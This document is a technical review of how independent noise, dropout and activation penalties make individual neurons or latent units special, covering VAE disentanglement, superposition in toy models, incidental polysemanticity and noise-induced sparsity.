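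They used dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of simple shapes, and two artificial datasets made by mapping a square into a higher-dimensional space, once linearly and once nonlinearly. For these datasets they calculated a disentanglement score by predicting each factor from each latent unit alone and measuring the gap between the best unit and the second best. A high score means that one unit predicts the factor well and the others do not. They also measured how far the decoder's local axes were from the latent units, with zero meaning perfect alignment. They could measure this distance for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) as well.

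| Dataset and measure | Independent noise | Correlated noise allowed | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, score | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, distance | 0.76 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Square, linear map, score | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square, linear map, distance | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Square, nonlinear map, score | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Square, nonlinear map, distance | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
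| MNIST, distance | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.83 |
| FashionMNIST, distance | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Independent noise gave the best alignment on every dataset, while the model with correlated noise did about as badly as the one with no noise. This is strong evidence that the independence of the noise matters, because both VAEs have noise and are pulled towards the same standard Gaussian. But the size of the effect varies a lot. On MNIST, the distance of 1.59 is closer to the 2.11 of a random decoder than to zero, and on dSprites, the score of 0.33 is far from what one factor per unit would give.

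Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latent units and a range of values for β. Disentanglement broadly increased with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when the noise was correlated.

### Directions of equal variance

The square datasets also show where the argument fails. The linear experiment above used a square with one side stretched to twice the length of the other. Rolínek and colleagues repeated it with other side ratios.

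| Ratio of the sides | Disentanglement score | Distance from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

When the sides were equal, each training run ended with the square at a different, apparently random angle. The decoder's two columns then have the same length, and any rotation keeps them orthogonal and equally long. The best noise variances are equal too, so the noise is isotropic and no longer favors the axes. Dropout also favors no particular rotation of two equally strong features.

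The square has natural axes, because its two coordinates are statistically independent and most rotated pairs of coordinates are not. A linear VAE can't use this independence, because its loss depends on the data only through means and covariances, which for a square are the same at every angle. Independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent directions, could find the directions of the sides from the shape of the distribution.

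Most real data won't have exactly equal variances, but nearly equal variances could also matter. At a ratio of 1.2, scores averaged well below 1 and varied widely between runs.

### Whether the axes are the true factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method, including a VAE, can recover the factors that generated the data from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets mix all of them and have the same distribution. If the factors are standard Gaussians, a rotation can produce such a set. For other distributions, we can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same data, so no method can tell from the data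 which set is the true one.

Locatello et al. (2019) trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods, seven datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick the good runs without labels. All of these models had independent Gaussian noise on each latent unit, so such noise is not enough to produce disentangled units reliably.

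The theorem is compatible with the argument about noise, because independent noise is an assumption built into the model, and it can favour one set of axes among many that fit the data equally well. But those axes follow the variance of the data, which need not match the factors a person would name. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by making small changes to the images in two standard datasets that preserved all the factors but altered the local directions of greatest variance. The disentanglement of the leading VAE methods dropped drastically, while a method that relies on the order of images in time was unaffected. The success of VAEs on the original datasets therefore depended a good deal on the match between variance and factors in those images.

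Later theory makes the assumptions explicit. Allen derives an exact condition for the best noise covariance in a VAE with a Gaussian decoder. For independent noise, it implies that a certain matrix of the decoder's derivatives should be diagonal, but only on average over the noise. The matrix is the sum of a first-derivative term and a second-derivative term, so it could be diagonal even if neither term is, because their off-diagonal entries could cancel. Allen suggests that such gaps may explain why disentanglement is inconsistent in practice. He proves that if the decoder meets his conditions at nearly every point and certain curvatures of the data distribution are distinct, the independent factors are unique up to order and sign. In the linear case, the curvature condition is the familiar requirement of unequal variances.

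*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) goes further and defines factors as properties that change the data in orthogonal directions. Under this definition and some technical conditions, it proves that independent factors can be recovered if at most one of them is Gaussian. Factors that depend on each other can also be recovered if every combination of their values is possible. This result is better read as a proposal for which assumption to add than as a challenge to the impossibility result, which is how the paper presents it, because Locatello and colleagues ruled out recovery for arbitrary decoders, not for decoders with orthogonal effects. Whether the factors people care about have orthogonal effects is an empirical question, and the altered datasets of Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the answer can depend on small details of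 the images.

Simon and colleagues also replaced the independent Gaussian noise of a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution that allows correlations. Averaged over ten seeds, the mutual information gap, a standard disentanglement score, fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes. This agrees with the full-covariance experiment of Rolínek and colleagues, which isolates the role of correlation better because the flexible noise can also take non-Gaussian shapes.

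## Dropout in a toy model of superposition

A linear autoencoder with two hidden units can store at most two independent features. If its outputs pass through a ReLU, it can store four or five, as long as each feature is rarely active. The feature directions must then overlap, which is called superposition. In 2023 two people added dropout to the simplest network that shows superposition and posted their results on an online forum. Both found that dropout singles out the neuron axes. One of them also found that low dropout rates push features away from the axes, while high rates pull features onto them.

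### The ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues designed the network, which they call the ReLU output model. Its input x is a list of feature strengths. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a smaller hidden layer and reconstructs it with the same weights:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

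The vector b holds one bias per output. Column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by that feature's importance.

The ReLU acts on the outputs, which correspond to features, and not on the hidden neurons. The loss therefore depends on W only through WᵀW, which contains the lengths of the feature directions and the overlaps between them. Replacing W with RW, where R is a rotation, leaves WᵀW unchanged, so training can determine the shape the directions form but not its orientation relative to the neurons.

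With dropout, the outputs depend on WᵀDW, where D is a random diagonal matrix, so a rotation no longer cancels. The average loss may still be the same at every angle, as in the linear networks.

Without dropout, the model uses the ReLU to store more features than it has hidden units. Two features can share a single hidden unit if their weights are 1 and −1. When only the first is active, with strength 0.8, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU replaces the −0.8 with zero. This arrangement, called an antipodal pair, fails when both features are active because they partly cancel, but sparse features are rarely active together.

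Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on five features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also raises its neighbours' outputs by about 0.31 times its own strength. Negative biases can remove much of this interference.

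### The direction of the longest feature

In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, part of a series on concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda suggested adding dropout to this model. He asked whether dropout on the hidden layer creates a privileged basis, whether the same geometric arrangements form, and whether feature directions become more or less aligned with the neurons. The hidden layer is a linear bottleneck, which Nanda compares to a transformer's residual stream and its queries, keys and values. Some transformers apply dropout in such places, where no activation function gives the axes a special role.

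One of the forum experiments measured orientation directly. Its author trained many networks, giving all features the same importance, and took the longest feature direction vector from each. Because the features are interchangeable, this amounts to picking a stored feature more or less at random. The author then scaled each vector to length 1 and plotted it, so each network with two hidden units became one point on a circle.

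Without dropout, the points were spread evenly around the circle, as expected from rotation invariance. With dropout, and with each feature active 20 per cent of the time, the points lay away from the neuron axes at low dropout rates and clustered at the axes above roughly 50 per cent. The clustering surprised the author, who had expected dropout either to have little effect or to push features away from the axes.

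Networks with more hidden units also showed alignment when features were sparse. The author plotted two coordinates of the direction at a time and inspected the weight matrices. In the matrices, individual features settled on single neurons only at dropout rates above about 50 per cent. With dense features, which are active most of the time, the effect of dropout on orientation disappeared or became much weaker, and the author had no explanation for this.

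The uniform circle without dropout is a good control because it rules out the optimizer and the starting weights as the source of the preferred axes, at least in the two-unit networks. Following only the longest feature is ambiguous for a pentagon, though. Under dropout, its five features lie at different angles to the axes and may end up with different lengths, so the longest could consistently be one that lies away from the axes even if the pentagon as a whole had no preferred orientation. This problem doesn't arise with two perpendicular opposite pairs, because the direction of any one feature determines the other three.

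A commenter on the post also measured the kurtosis of the hidden activations. If features lie along neurons, a sparse feature gives its neuron many values near zero and a few large ones, which produces heavy tails and high kurtosis. Mixing many features in each neuron brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian. The commenter found that kurtosis increased with the dropout rate and took this as further evidence of a privileged basis.

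The kurtosis evidence is weaker than the plots of directions. Dropout adds zeros, so if the commenter measured activations after the mask, kurtosis would rise without any change in the weights. For a neuron with Gaussian activations, setting half the values to zero raises the excess kurtosis from 0 to 3. Sparse features in a small hidden layer also produce heavy tails along most directions, not only along the neurons. A better test would measure activations before the mask and compare kurtosis along the neurons with kurtosis along randomly rotated axes.

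### Less superposition, at a cost

The other experiment, a hackathon project by Pona (2023) called *Superposition and Dropout*, added dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' original set-up, in which features decrease in importance. With five features and two hidden units, the network without dropout went from storing two perpendicular features to storing all five in a pentagon as sparsity increased. With dropout, the network still stored more features when they were sparser, but it got no further than opposite pairs and never stored all five. Its feature directions also lined up with the neurons.

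The loss of the pentagon may be related to the biases. A pentagon works best with negative biases, which remove the interference between neighbours. Under dropout, a positive bias becomes more useful because it gives an output a reasonable default when the neurons that carry its feature are dropped. An opposite pair does not need a negative bias, since the ReLU already removes its interference. This explanation is an inference from the model, and Pona did not test it.

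Larger networks, with 20 features and five hidden units, gave a similar result. Pona measured the length of each feature's direction and its overlap with the others, and found that networks with a dropout rate of 0.4 used less superposition at high sparsity. The transition from separate features to superposition was also much more gradual than the abrupt changes Elhage and colleagues had found without dropout.

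Dense features of unequal importance were an exception. Without dropout, the network represented only the most important features, at right angles to each other. Dropout made it represent some of the less important features weakly as well, which increased the overlap. Pona saw this in linear networks too, but not when all features were equally important. He suggests that dropout shifts part of each important feature into the biases and reduces the average interference between features, so superposition does less harm.

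A simpler explanation involves the neurons' average activity. A dense feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3 and the square of its mean is 1/4. If a neuron carries only this feature, three quarters of its dropout noise comes from its average activity, which is the same for every input and so carries no information. Small negative weights on unimportant features lower the neuron's mean activity and thus its noise. For small weights, the noise reduction is proportional to the weights, while the added interference is proportional to their square, so a small enough negative weight always reduces noise more than it adds interference. If all features are equally important, the network has many equally good sets of directions even without dropout, and it can use one with zero mean activity without adding overlap. This would explain why the exception appears only with unequal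 importance, but nobody seems to have checked the signs of the weak weights.

Pona's networks reconstructed their inputs less well with dropout, and longer training did not close the gap. At a dropout rate of 0.15, loss and superposition were both between their values without dropout and at 0.4. A badly trained network might also show little superposition, so Pona trained a network without dropout only until it matched the dropout network's performance. The network without dropout still had much more superposition. This control shows that higher loss alone does not account for the difference, but it does not show that the noise has to act on separate neurons. Equal-variance Gaussian noise, which does not single out any axes, could also make superposition less worthwhile.

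Both experiments also measured the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature, m/‖W‖², where m is the number of hidden units and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Elhage and colleagues introduced this measure, reasoning that a stored feature has a squared length of about 1, so ‖W‖² roughly counts the stored features. Dropout generally increased the measure, but the orientation experiment found exceptions at low dropout rates and certain sparsities. Pona also found an exception for dense features, which he attributed to partly represented features.

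The number of dimensions per feature can mislead under dropout. Neither write-up mentions whether the surviving activations were divided by 1 − p. If they were, the division enlarges the output, so the best squared length for a feature on its own neuron is 1 − p instead of 1. At p = 0.4, this would raise the number of dimensions per feature by two thirds even if the network stored the same features. The missing pentagon is therefore better evidence than this measure that dropout reduces superposition.

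### Two explanations that cancel

Pona suggests that dropout discourages superposition because a feature carried by n neurons escapes disturbance with probability only (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the dropout rate. At p = 0.4, a feature on one neuron escapes 60 per cent of the time and a feature on five neurons about 8 per cent. He calls this explanation mostly speculative. If it is right, features should also move onto single neurons at any dropout rate.

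The variance argument, from the earlier comparison of one neuron with four, predicts that features will spread across neurons. This fits the results at low dropout rates, where features avoid the axes, but not at high rates, where they align with them. Neither argument alone can explain a preference that changes with the rate.

Both arguments cover only the damaged feature. We can include the others in a small case. Suppose two hidden units store four equally important features as two opposite pairs, perpendicular to each other. The pairs lie either along the hidden units' axes or at 45 degrees to them. All biases are zero, the weights are scaled so that an undamaged feature is reconstructed exactly, and one feature is active with strength 1.

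| Neurons that survive | Probability | Average squared error, aligned | Average squared error, at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | p² | 1 | 1 |

If only one neuron survives, the aligned code either loses the feature or keeps it intact, so its average squared error is 0.5. The code at 45 degrees always keeps half of the feature, for a squared error of 0.25. But the surviving neuron also outputs 0.5 for an absent feature of the other pair, which adds another 0.25. The total is again 0.5, so spreading the feature across both neurons gives no advantage.

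The total error is p in both cases and at every other angle. So when features are active one at a time and the biases are zero, dropout has no preferred orientation at any dropout rate, although a single feature considered alone does have preferred axes. Any overall preference must come from inputs with several active features or from the biases.

### Why the preference may change near 50 per cent

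These two remaining effects pull in opposite directions. The following calculation is an inference from the model, not a result from either experiment.

Two features from different pairs are sometimes active together, which favours mixed codes. If their strengths are 1 and 0.5, losing one neuron in the aligned code removes one of the features, and the squared errors for the two possible losses add up to 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. At 45 degrees, losing one neuron reduces the first output to 0.75 and raises the second to 0.75, for a squared error of 0.125. Losing the other would make the second output −0.25, but the ReLU sets it to zero, and the squared error is 0.875. The total is therefore 1, compared with 1.25 without the ReLU.

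The biases give aligned codes an advantage. When an aligned feature of strength 1 loses its neuron, a small positive bias b reduces the squared error from 1 to (1 − b)². When a mixed code at 45 degrees loses one neuron, one output is 0.5 but should be 1, and another is 0.5 but should be 0. Adding b improves the first and worsens the second, so the combined error is 0.5 + 2b², slightly more than the 0.5 without the bias. A mixed code gains from the bias only if it loses both neurons.

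A positive bias also adds a small error for every absent feature, which limits how large the bias should be. Let f be the probability that a feature is active. For rare features, the best bias is about pf/2 in the aligned code and p²f/2 at 45 degrees. The aligned code's benefit from the bias therefore grows with the dropout rate, while the dropout rate has no effect on how often features are active together.

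If features are rare enough that only terms up to f² matter, turning the aligned pairs by a small angle φ, in radians, changes the average loss by about

2f² p(1 − p)(2p − 1) φ.

This is negative when p is below 0.5, so turning the pairs away from the neurons improves the loss. Above 0.5 it is positive, and the pairs should stay on the neurons. Comparing all angles gives these best orientations:

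| Dropout rate | Best angle between a pair and its nearest neuron axis |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23° |
| 0.2 | 20° |
| 0.3 | 15° |
| 0.4 | 8° |
| 0.5 and above | 0° |

The change at 0.5 agrees with the orientation experiment. It may also explain why Pona found aligned features at a dropout rate of only 0.4, since 8 degrees is hard to see in a plot. However, his features had unequal importance, which the calculation doesn't cover. Dividing by 1 − p makes no difference, because the weights can compensate.

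The preference is weak. When features are active 20 per cent of the time, the loss for the best orientation is at most a few per cent lower than for the alternatives. The calculation covers only four features in two units, and the terms it leaves out could shift the threshold. Larger networks can arrange their features in many more ways, so their agreement with the 50 per cent threshold could be a coincidence. The two-unit case allows a more specific test. As the dropout rate increases from 0.1 to 0.5, the points on the circle should move gradually towards the axes. If they jump from one orientation to another, some other mechanism must be involved.

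Dense features of equal importance should show no preference, which fits the orientation experiment. Elhage and colleagues note that nothing distinguishes individual features in that case, so the network can store arbitrary mixtures of them. The network then behaves much like the linear autoencoder with equally strong features. The longest feature vector is then also a poor indicator of the code's orientation.

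### Later work

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. *Understanding neurons*, a public tracker of Nanda's open problems, links one post under the question about dropout and lists one other person, who took it up in April 2023. Both write-ups are informal, and neither gives a theory of why features go from avoiding the axes to aligning with them. Both experiments found that dropout can align features with neurons in this model, which is enough to answer Nanda's question, but the evidence that features avoid the axes at low dropout rates comes from one experiment.

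*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) continues the theoretical work on the toy model, but without dropout in the hidden layer. It studies when equally important features share dimensions and when the network leaves some of them out. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that dropout also reduces superposition in trained networks outside this model. Their measure estimates how many features a layer represents relative to its number of neurons, so it cannot detect whether those features align with individual neurons.

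## The shape of the noise when neurons outnumber features

In the toy model with dropout, the hidden layer had fewer neurons than features, so storing every feature meant sharing neurons. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed that features can also end up sharing a neuron when the layer has enough neurons for all of them. Two features start on the same neuron by chance, and training keeps them there. This can only happen if something makes features settle on single neurons. A penalty on activity can do this, and per-unit noise can too, but only if its distribution has the right shape.

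### An autoencoder with neurons to spare

The network is a variant of the ReLU output model with n features, m ≥ n hidden neurons, tied weights and no biases. Each input has exactly one active feature, with strength 1. Let Wᵢ be the vector of m weights that connect feature i to the hidden neurons. When feature i is active, the hidden activations are Wᵢ, and the output for feature j is ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ). The reconstruction is perfect if every Wᵢ has length 1 and no two have a positive dot product.

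Many arrangements meet these conditions. Each feature can have its own neuron, or two features can share one as an antipodal pair, which causes no interference here because they are never active together. A third feature on the same neuron would have the same sign as one of the other two and interfere with it.

So far the loss depends only on lengths and overlaps, so rotating the code doesn't change it. Lecomte and colleagues break this symmetry with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the activations. For a feature on one neuron, with activations (1, 0), the sum is 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which sums to 1.41. Among all vectors of a given length, those with a single nonzero entry have the smallest sum of absolute values, so the penalty favours features that lie along neurons.

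### How one neuron wins

Because hidden activations and weights are the same numbers here, the full loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |Wᵢₖ|].

The first term pulls each vector towards length 1, the second pushes apart vectors with a positive overlap, and the third shrinks all nonzero weights. If we ignore the second term and drop constant factors, gradient descent changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

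(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for all weights. Weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink towards zero. This threshold rises as the vector approaches length 1. With λ = 0.01, it rises from 0.1 at a squared length of 0.9 to 0.5 at 0.98. Two equal weights of about 0.7 can balance at the threshold, but if one becomes slightly larger, it grows and the other shrinks to zero.

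Lecomte and colleagues estimate that the number of nonzero weights per feature falls as 1/(λt)² with training time t, reaching one when t is about 1/λ. In their experiments on polysemantic neurons, every weight ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1. The neuron that keeps a nonzero weight for a feature is usually the one whose random starting weight for that feature was largest in absolute value.

### Counting the collisions

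All m neurons are equally likely to have the largest starting weight for a feature, so any two features share the same top neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about n²/(2m).

If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both weights on the shared neuron drop to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so neither weight is driven to zero and the neuron stays polysemantic. Each case has probability one half, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m.

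For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features at widths across this range. The number of polysemantic neurons scaled as n²/m, and the factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate. The derivation has a gap, because they could not prove how often the largest starting weight stays the largest once interference is included.

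Adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove this kind of polysemanticity. A layer with 256 features would need about 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number down to one. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a more efficient but untested remedy, which is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train further, in the hope that each copy will take one feature.

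### Features that never occur together

One commenter on the post suspected that the result depended on the training data. No input contained two features, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features occurred together often enough and training lasted long enough.

Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption but considered it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. He also agreed that it would be good to test how the frequency of co-occurrence changes the result, but the post does not include such a test.

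Judging from the model, both may be partly right. To leave a shared neuron, a feature first needs a small weight ε on an unused one. With tied weights, this raises the feature's output by only about ε², while the L1 penalty rises by λε, which is larger when ε is small. Once formed, a collision can therefore persist even if the two features often occur together. Co-occurrence would have to separate them earlier, while each feature still has weights on many neurons.

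The reader also asked why the L1 penalty was needed, since sharing has no downside without it. Lecomte replied that without the penalty, the layer would be rotationally symmetric, so counting the features on a single neuron would be meaningless. The reader accepted this.

Polysemantic neurons also appear in other networks with more neurons than features. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network with 16 first-layer neurons that learned a task with eight logical clauses. Using one neuron per clause would have avoided all interference, but the network learned to use overlapping groups of neurons. This example does not establish that the starting weights caused the overlap. To show that a layer stores more features than its m neurons, Shi and colleagues look for evidence that more than m can be recovered.

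### Why the fourth moment matters

Few networks are trained with an L1 penalty on activations, and Lecomte and colleagues say that the penalty is not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks. Their later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), identifies neural noise as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. Noise on the hidden neurons can replace the penalty if its excess kurtosis is negative, meaning its tails are lighter than a Gaussian's.

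Suppose each hidden neuron k receives independent noise ξₖ with mean zero, variance σ² and a symmetric distribution. The output for feature j then receives a disturbance

z = Σₖ Wⱼₖ ξₖ

before its ReLU. The variance of z is σ²‖Wⱼ‖², which depends only on the length of the vector, and the third moment is zero by symmetry. The fourth moment is the first that can depend on direction.

Let κ be the excess kurtosis of the noise on each neuron, so that the average of ξₖ⁴ is (3 + κ)σ⁴. When we expand z⁴ and take the average, the only terms that survive are those in which every neuron's noise appears an even number of times. Adding them up gives

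average of z⁴ = 3σ⁴‖Wⱼ‖⁴ + κσ⁴ Σₖ Wⱼₖ⁴.

For a vector of length 1, the sum Σₖ Wⱼₖ⁴ is 1 if the feature lies on a single neuron and 1/m if it spreads evenly over all m. Gaussian noise has κ = 0, so the second term vanishes and the direction makes no difference, as expected for isotropic noise. If the noise on each neuron is +σ or −σ with equal probability, κ is −2, the lowest possible value. The noise on a feature that lies on one neuron is then exactly ±σ, while the noise on a feature spread over many neurons is a sum of many small terms, which is nearly Gaussian and occasionally much larger than σ.

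These rare large disturbances affect the average squared error only because the outputs pass through a ReLU. If an absent feature's direction has a negative overlap with the active feature's, its output before the ReLU would be −a without noise. A disturbance then causes an error only if it exceeds a, and the error is the excess. For ±σ noise and a weight vector of length 1, the average squared errors are as follows, in units of σ².

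| Output before ReLU, without noise | Feature on one neuron | Spread over four neurons | Spread over very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5σ | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| −σ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With Gaussian noise of the same variance, the last column would apply to every code, aligned or not.

When z is close to Gaussian, the error is approximately its Gaussian value plus

(κ/12) · σa · φ(a/σ) · Σₖ Wⱼₖ⁴,

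where φ is the standard Gaussian density. A negative κ makes this term negative, so concentrating the weights on fewer neurons lowers the loss. The resulting pull on each weight is proportional to its cube. Large weights therefore gain more in relative terms than small ones, and the competition again favours a single winner. Once features settle on single neurons, chance collisions can occur as before.

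This calculation is an inference from the model. It requires that the noise be too small to switch off the active feature's output and that some outputs be below zero. The shape of the noise has no effect at a = 0, and its effect has the opposite sign when a is above zero. Training tends to produce negative outputs because it penalises positive overlaps but not negative ones.

Heavy-tailed noise has the opposite effect. Laplace noise, for example, has an excess kurtosis of 3, which makes it better to spread each feature over many neurons. Both kinds of noise give the layer a privileged basis, but only light-tailed noise favours axis alignment.

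Dropout noise can have negative or positive excess kurtosis, depending on the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.5, dropout changes a neuron's activation h by +h or −h, which gives an excess kurtosis of −2. At a rate of 0.1, the excess kurtosis is about 5. Kurtosis describes only part of dropout's effect, because the noise's variance also depends on each neuron's activity, and its distribution is asymmetric at rates other than 0.5.

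### Gaussian noise on the inputs

Training with Gaussian noise can produce specialised neurons, even though Gaussian noise on hidden neurons has no preferred axes. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the inputs of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and trained it to reconstruct the clean input. As the noise increased, fewer hidden neurons fired for each input. They offer this as an alternative to the theory that neurons in the brain fire sparsely mainly to save energy.

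Let rᵢ be the error in output i without noise, ηⱼ the change that the noise causes in the activation of hidden neuron j, and Dᵢⱼ the weight from that neuron to the output. Writing E for the average over the noise, the average squared error in output i is

rᵢ² − 2rᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ E[ηⱼ] + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ² E[ηⱼ²] + Σ_{j≠k} DᵢⱼDᵢₖ E[ηⱼηₖ].

The noise contributes the last three terms, which Bricken and colleagues call implicit loss terms.

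The first term depends on the margin, the distance between a neuron's input and the ReLU's threshold at zero. Near the threshold, the ReLU cuts off downward noise but lets upward noise through, so the average activation shifts upward. If the noise reaching the neuron has standard deviation s, this shift is 0.40s at the threshold but less than 0.01s when the input is 2s away on either side. The shift is therefore very small for neurons that are clearly on or clearly off. The term's sign depends on rᵢ, so it isn't always a penalty, but an unwanted shift is hard to correct when it varies from input to input.

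Sparsity comes from the squared changes E[ηⱼ²]. A neuron whose input is 2s above the threshold passes on about 96 per cent of the noise variance, while one 2s below it passes on less than 1 per cent. Neurons that are not needed for an input should therefore be off.

The last term concerns pairs of neurons. All hidden neurons receive the same input noise, so two neurons with similar incoming weights make similar errors, and these add up if their outgoing weights are similar too. The network can reduce this combined error by having neurons respond to different parts or patterns of the input.

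Together, these terms favour neurons that are off by default and fire strongly for a particular pattern. The trained networks largely matched this description. With 10,000 hidden neurons and inputs derived from CIFAR-10 images, the biases became negative and converged to a common value, and the number of active neurons became nearly the same for every input. In networks trained on raw pixels, many neurons learned to detect edges of a particular orientation or small spots that contrast with their surroundings, much like cells in the visual cortex and retina.

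Much of the sparsity remained after the noise was gone. Bricken and colleagues gradually reduced the noise in image classifiers to zero and then counted the active neurons. About 66 per cent were active in the network trained without noise, compared with 55 per cent after training at σ = 0.1 and 45 per cent at σ = 0.3. Both networks trained with noise reached 94.3 per cent validation accuracy, compared with 93.4 per cent for the one trained without it.

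They also trained small three-layer language models, adding noise in front of each layer's block of neurons for the first 200,000 of 1.7 million training steps.

| Noise early in training | Active neurons, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| σ = 3 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 44.0% |
| σ = 8 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 42.0% |

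Other networks did less well. AlexNet lost about 20 percentage points of validation accuracy after noisy training, and its apparent sparsity came from dead neurons, which don't fire for any input. Even the simple autoencoder did not always become sparse. On the easier image data, plain gradient descent with a small learning rate or large batches left about half of its neurons active.

The evidence that neurons became specialised is weaker than the evidence that they fired rarely. Bricken and colleagues judged the learned patterns by eye, and by standard similarity measures the unstructured weights of the noise-free network were more distinct from one another. They did find that, in networks trained with more noise, the changes that noise caused in activations were less correlated. But sparse firing does not imply one feature per neuron, because a neuron shared by two rare features is also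 silent most of the time, as in the collisions Lecomte and colleagues describe.

### Where the preferred axes come from

In this network, the hidden neurons get their special role from the ReLU. Without it, the hidden layer would be rotation-invariant for any distribution of input noise, even one that affects some pixels much more than others, because the noise enters before the layer. Input noise can therefore give individual hidden neurons a special role only through a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately.

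The experiments are consistent with this. Bricken and colleagues found the same relation between noise and sparsity with Laplace noise as with Gaussian noise, although the two differ in excess kurtosis. Randomly replacing pixels with extreme values also made the networks sparser. If the shape of the noise had created the axes, as it does when the noise acts on the hidden neurons themselves, changing that shape should have had a larger effect.

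Changing the activation function did matter. GELU and ELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU, also gave sparse networks, though less sparse than ReLU on raw pixels, but tanh did not. All of these functions have flat regions, where input noise barely changes the output, and training pushed neurons towards these regions. ReLU is flat where the neuron is off. Tanh is flat at both ends, so a neuron can avoid noise by being strongly positive or strongly negative instead of silent. The results for sigmoid, which is also flat at both ends, are inconsistent. The main text groups it with tanh, but an appendix reports that sigmoid networks also became sparser on raw pixels, without learning edge detectors.

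The size of the noise also matters. Very small noise acts only as a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. Networks trained with that penalty instead of noise became neither sparse nor specialised. This fits the role of the threshold, because the margin has an effect only when the noise is large enough to switch neurons on or off.

When Bricken and colleagues added noise only in front of the second or third layer of a deeper network, the earlier layers developed very large weights and biases, which made the activations so large that the noise hardly disturbed them. The tied weights in Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder prevent this, because larger hidden activations would also make the outputs too large. Dropout prevents it in any network, because its noise grows in proportion to the activation.

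## Noise that grows with a neuron's activity, in brains and in artificial networks

Like dropout noise, the noise in biological neurons grows with their activity. Models of the eye and the visual cortex use noise and the energy that firing uses up to explain which patterns neurons respond to. In the most closely related experiment on artificial networks, noise that depended on activity made neurons separate into groups, one for each input.

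### How noisy neurons are

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses of a standard size, and a stronger response means more spikes. If an animal sees the same image many times, the number of spikes differs from one viewing to the next. *Poisson-Like Spiking in Circuits with Probabilistic Synapses* (Moreno-Bote, 2014) describes recordings from the cortex in which the variance of this count is closely proportional to its mean. The ratio of variance to mean, called the Fano factor, stays roughly constant at firing rates from a few spikes per second to hundreds, even within a single neuron.

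A Poisson process has a Fano factor of exactly 1. A Poisson neuron that averages 4 spikes has a standard deviation of 2, or 50 per cent of its response, and one that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10, or 10 per cent. The noise therefore shrinks relative to the response as the neuron fires more. Under dropout at a rate of 0.5, the standard deviation is 100 per cent of the activation, however large the activation is.

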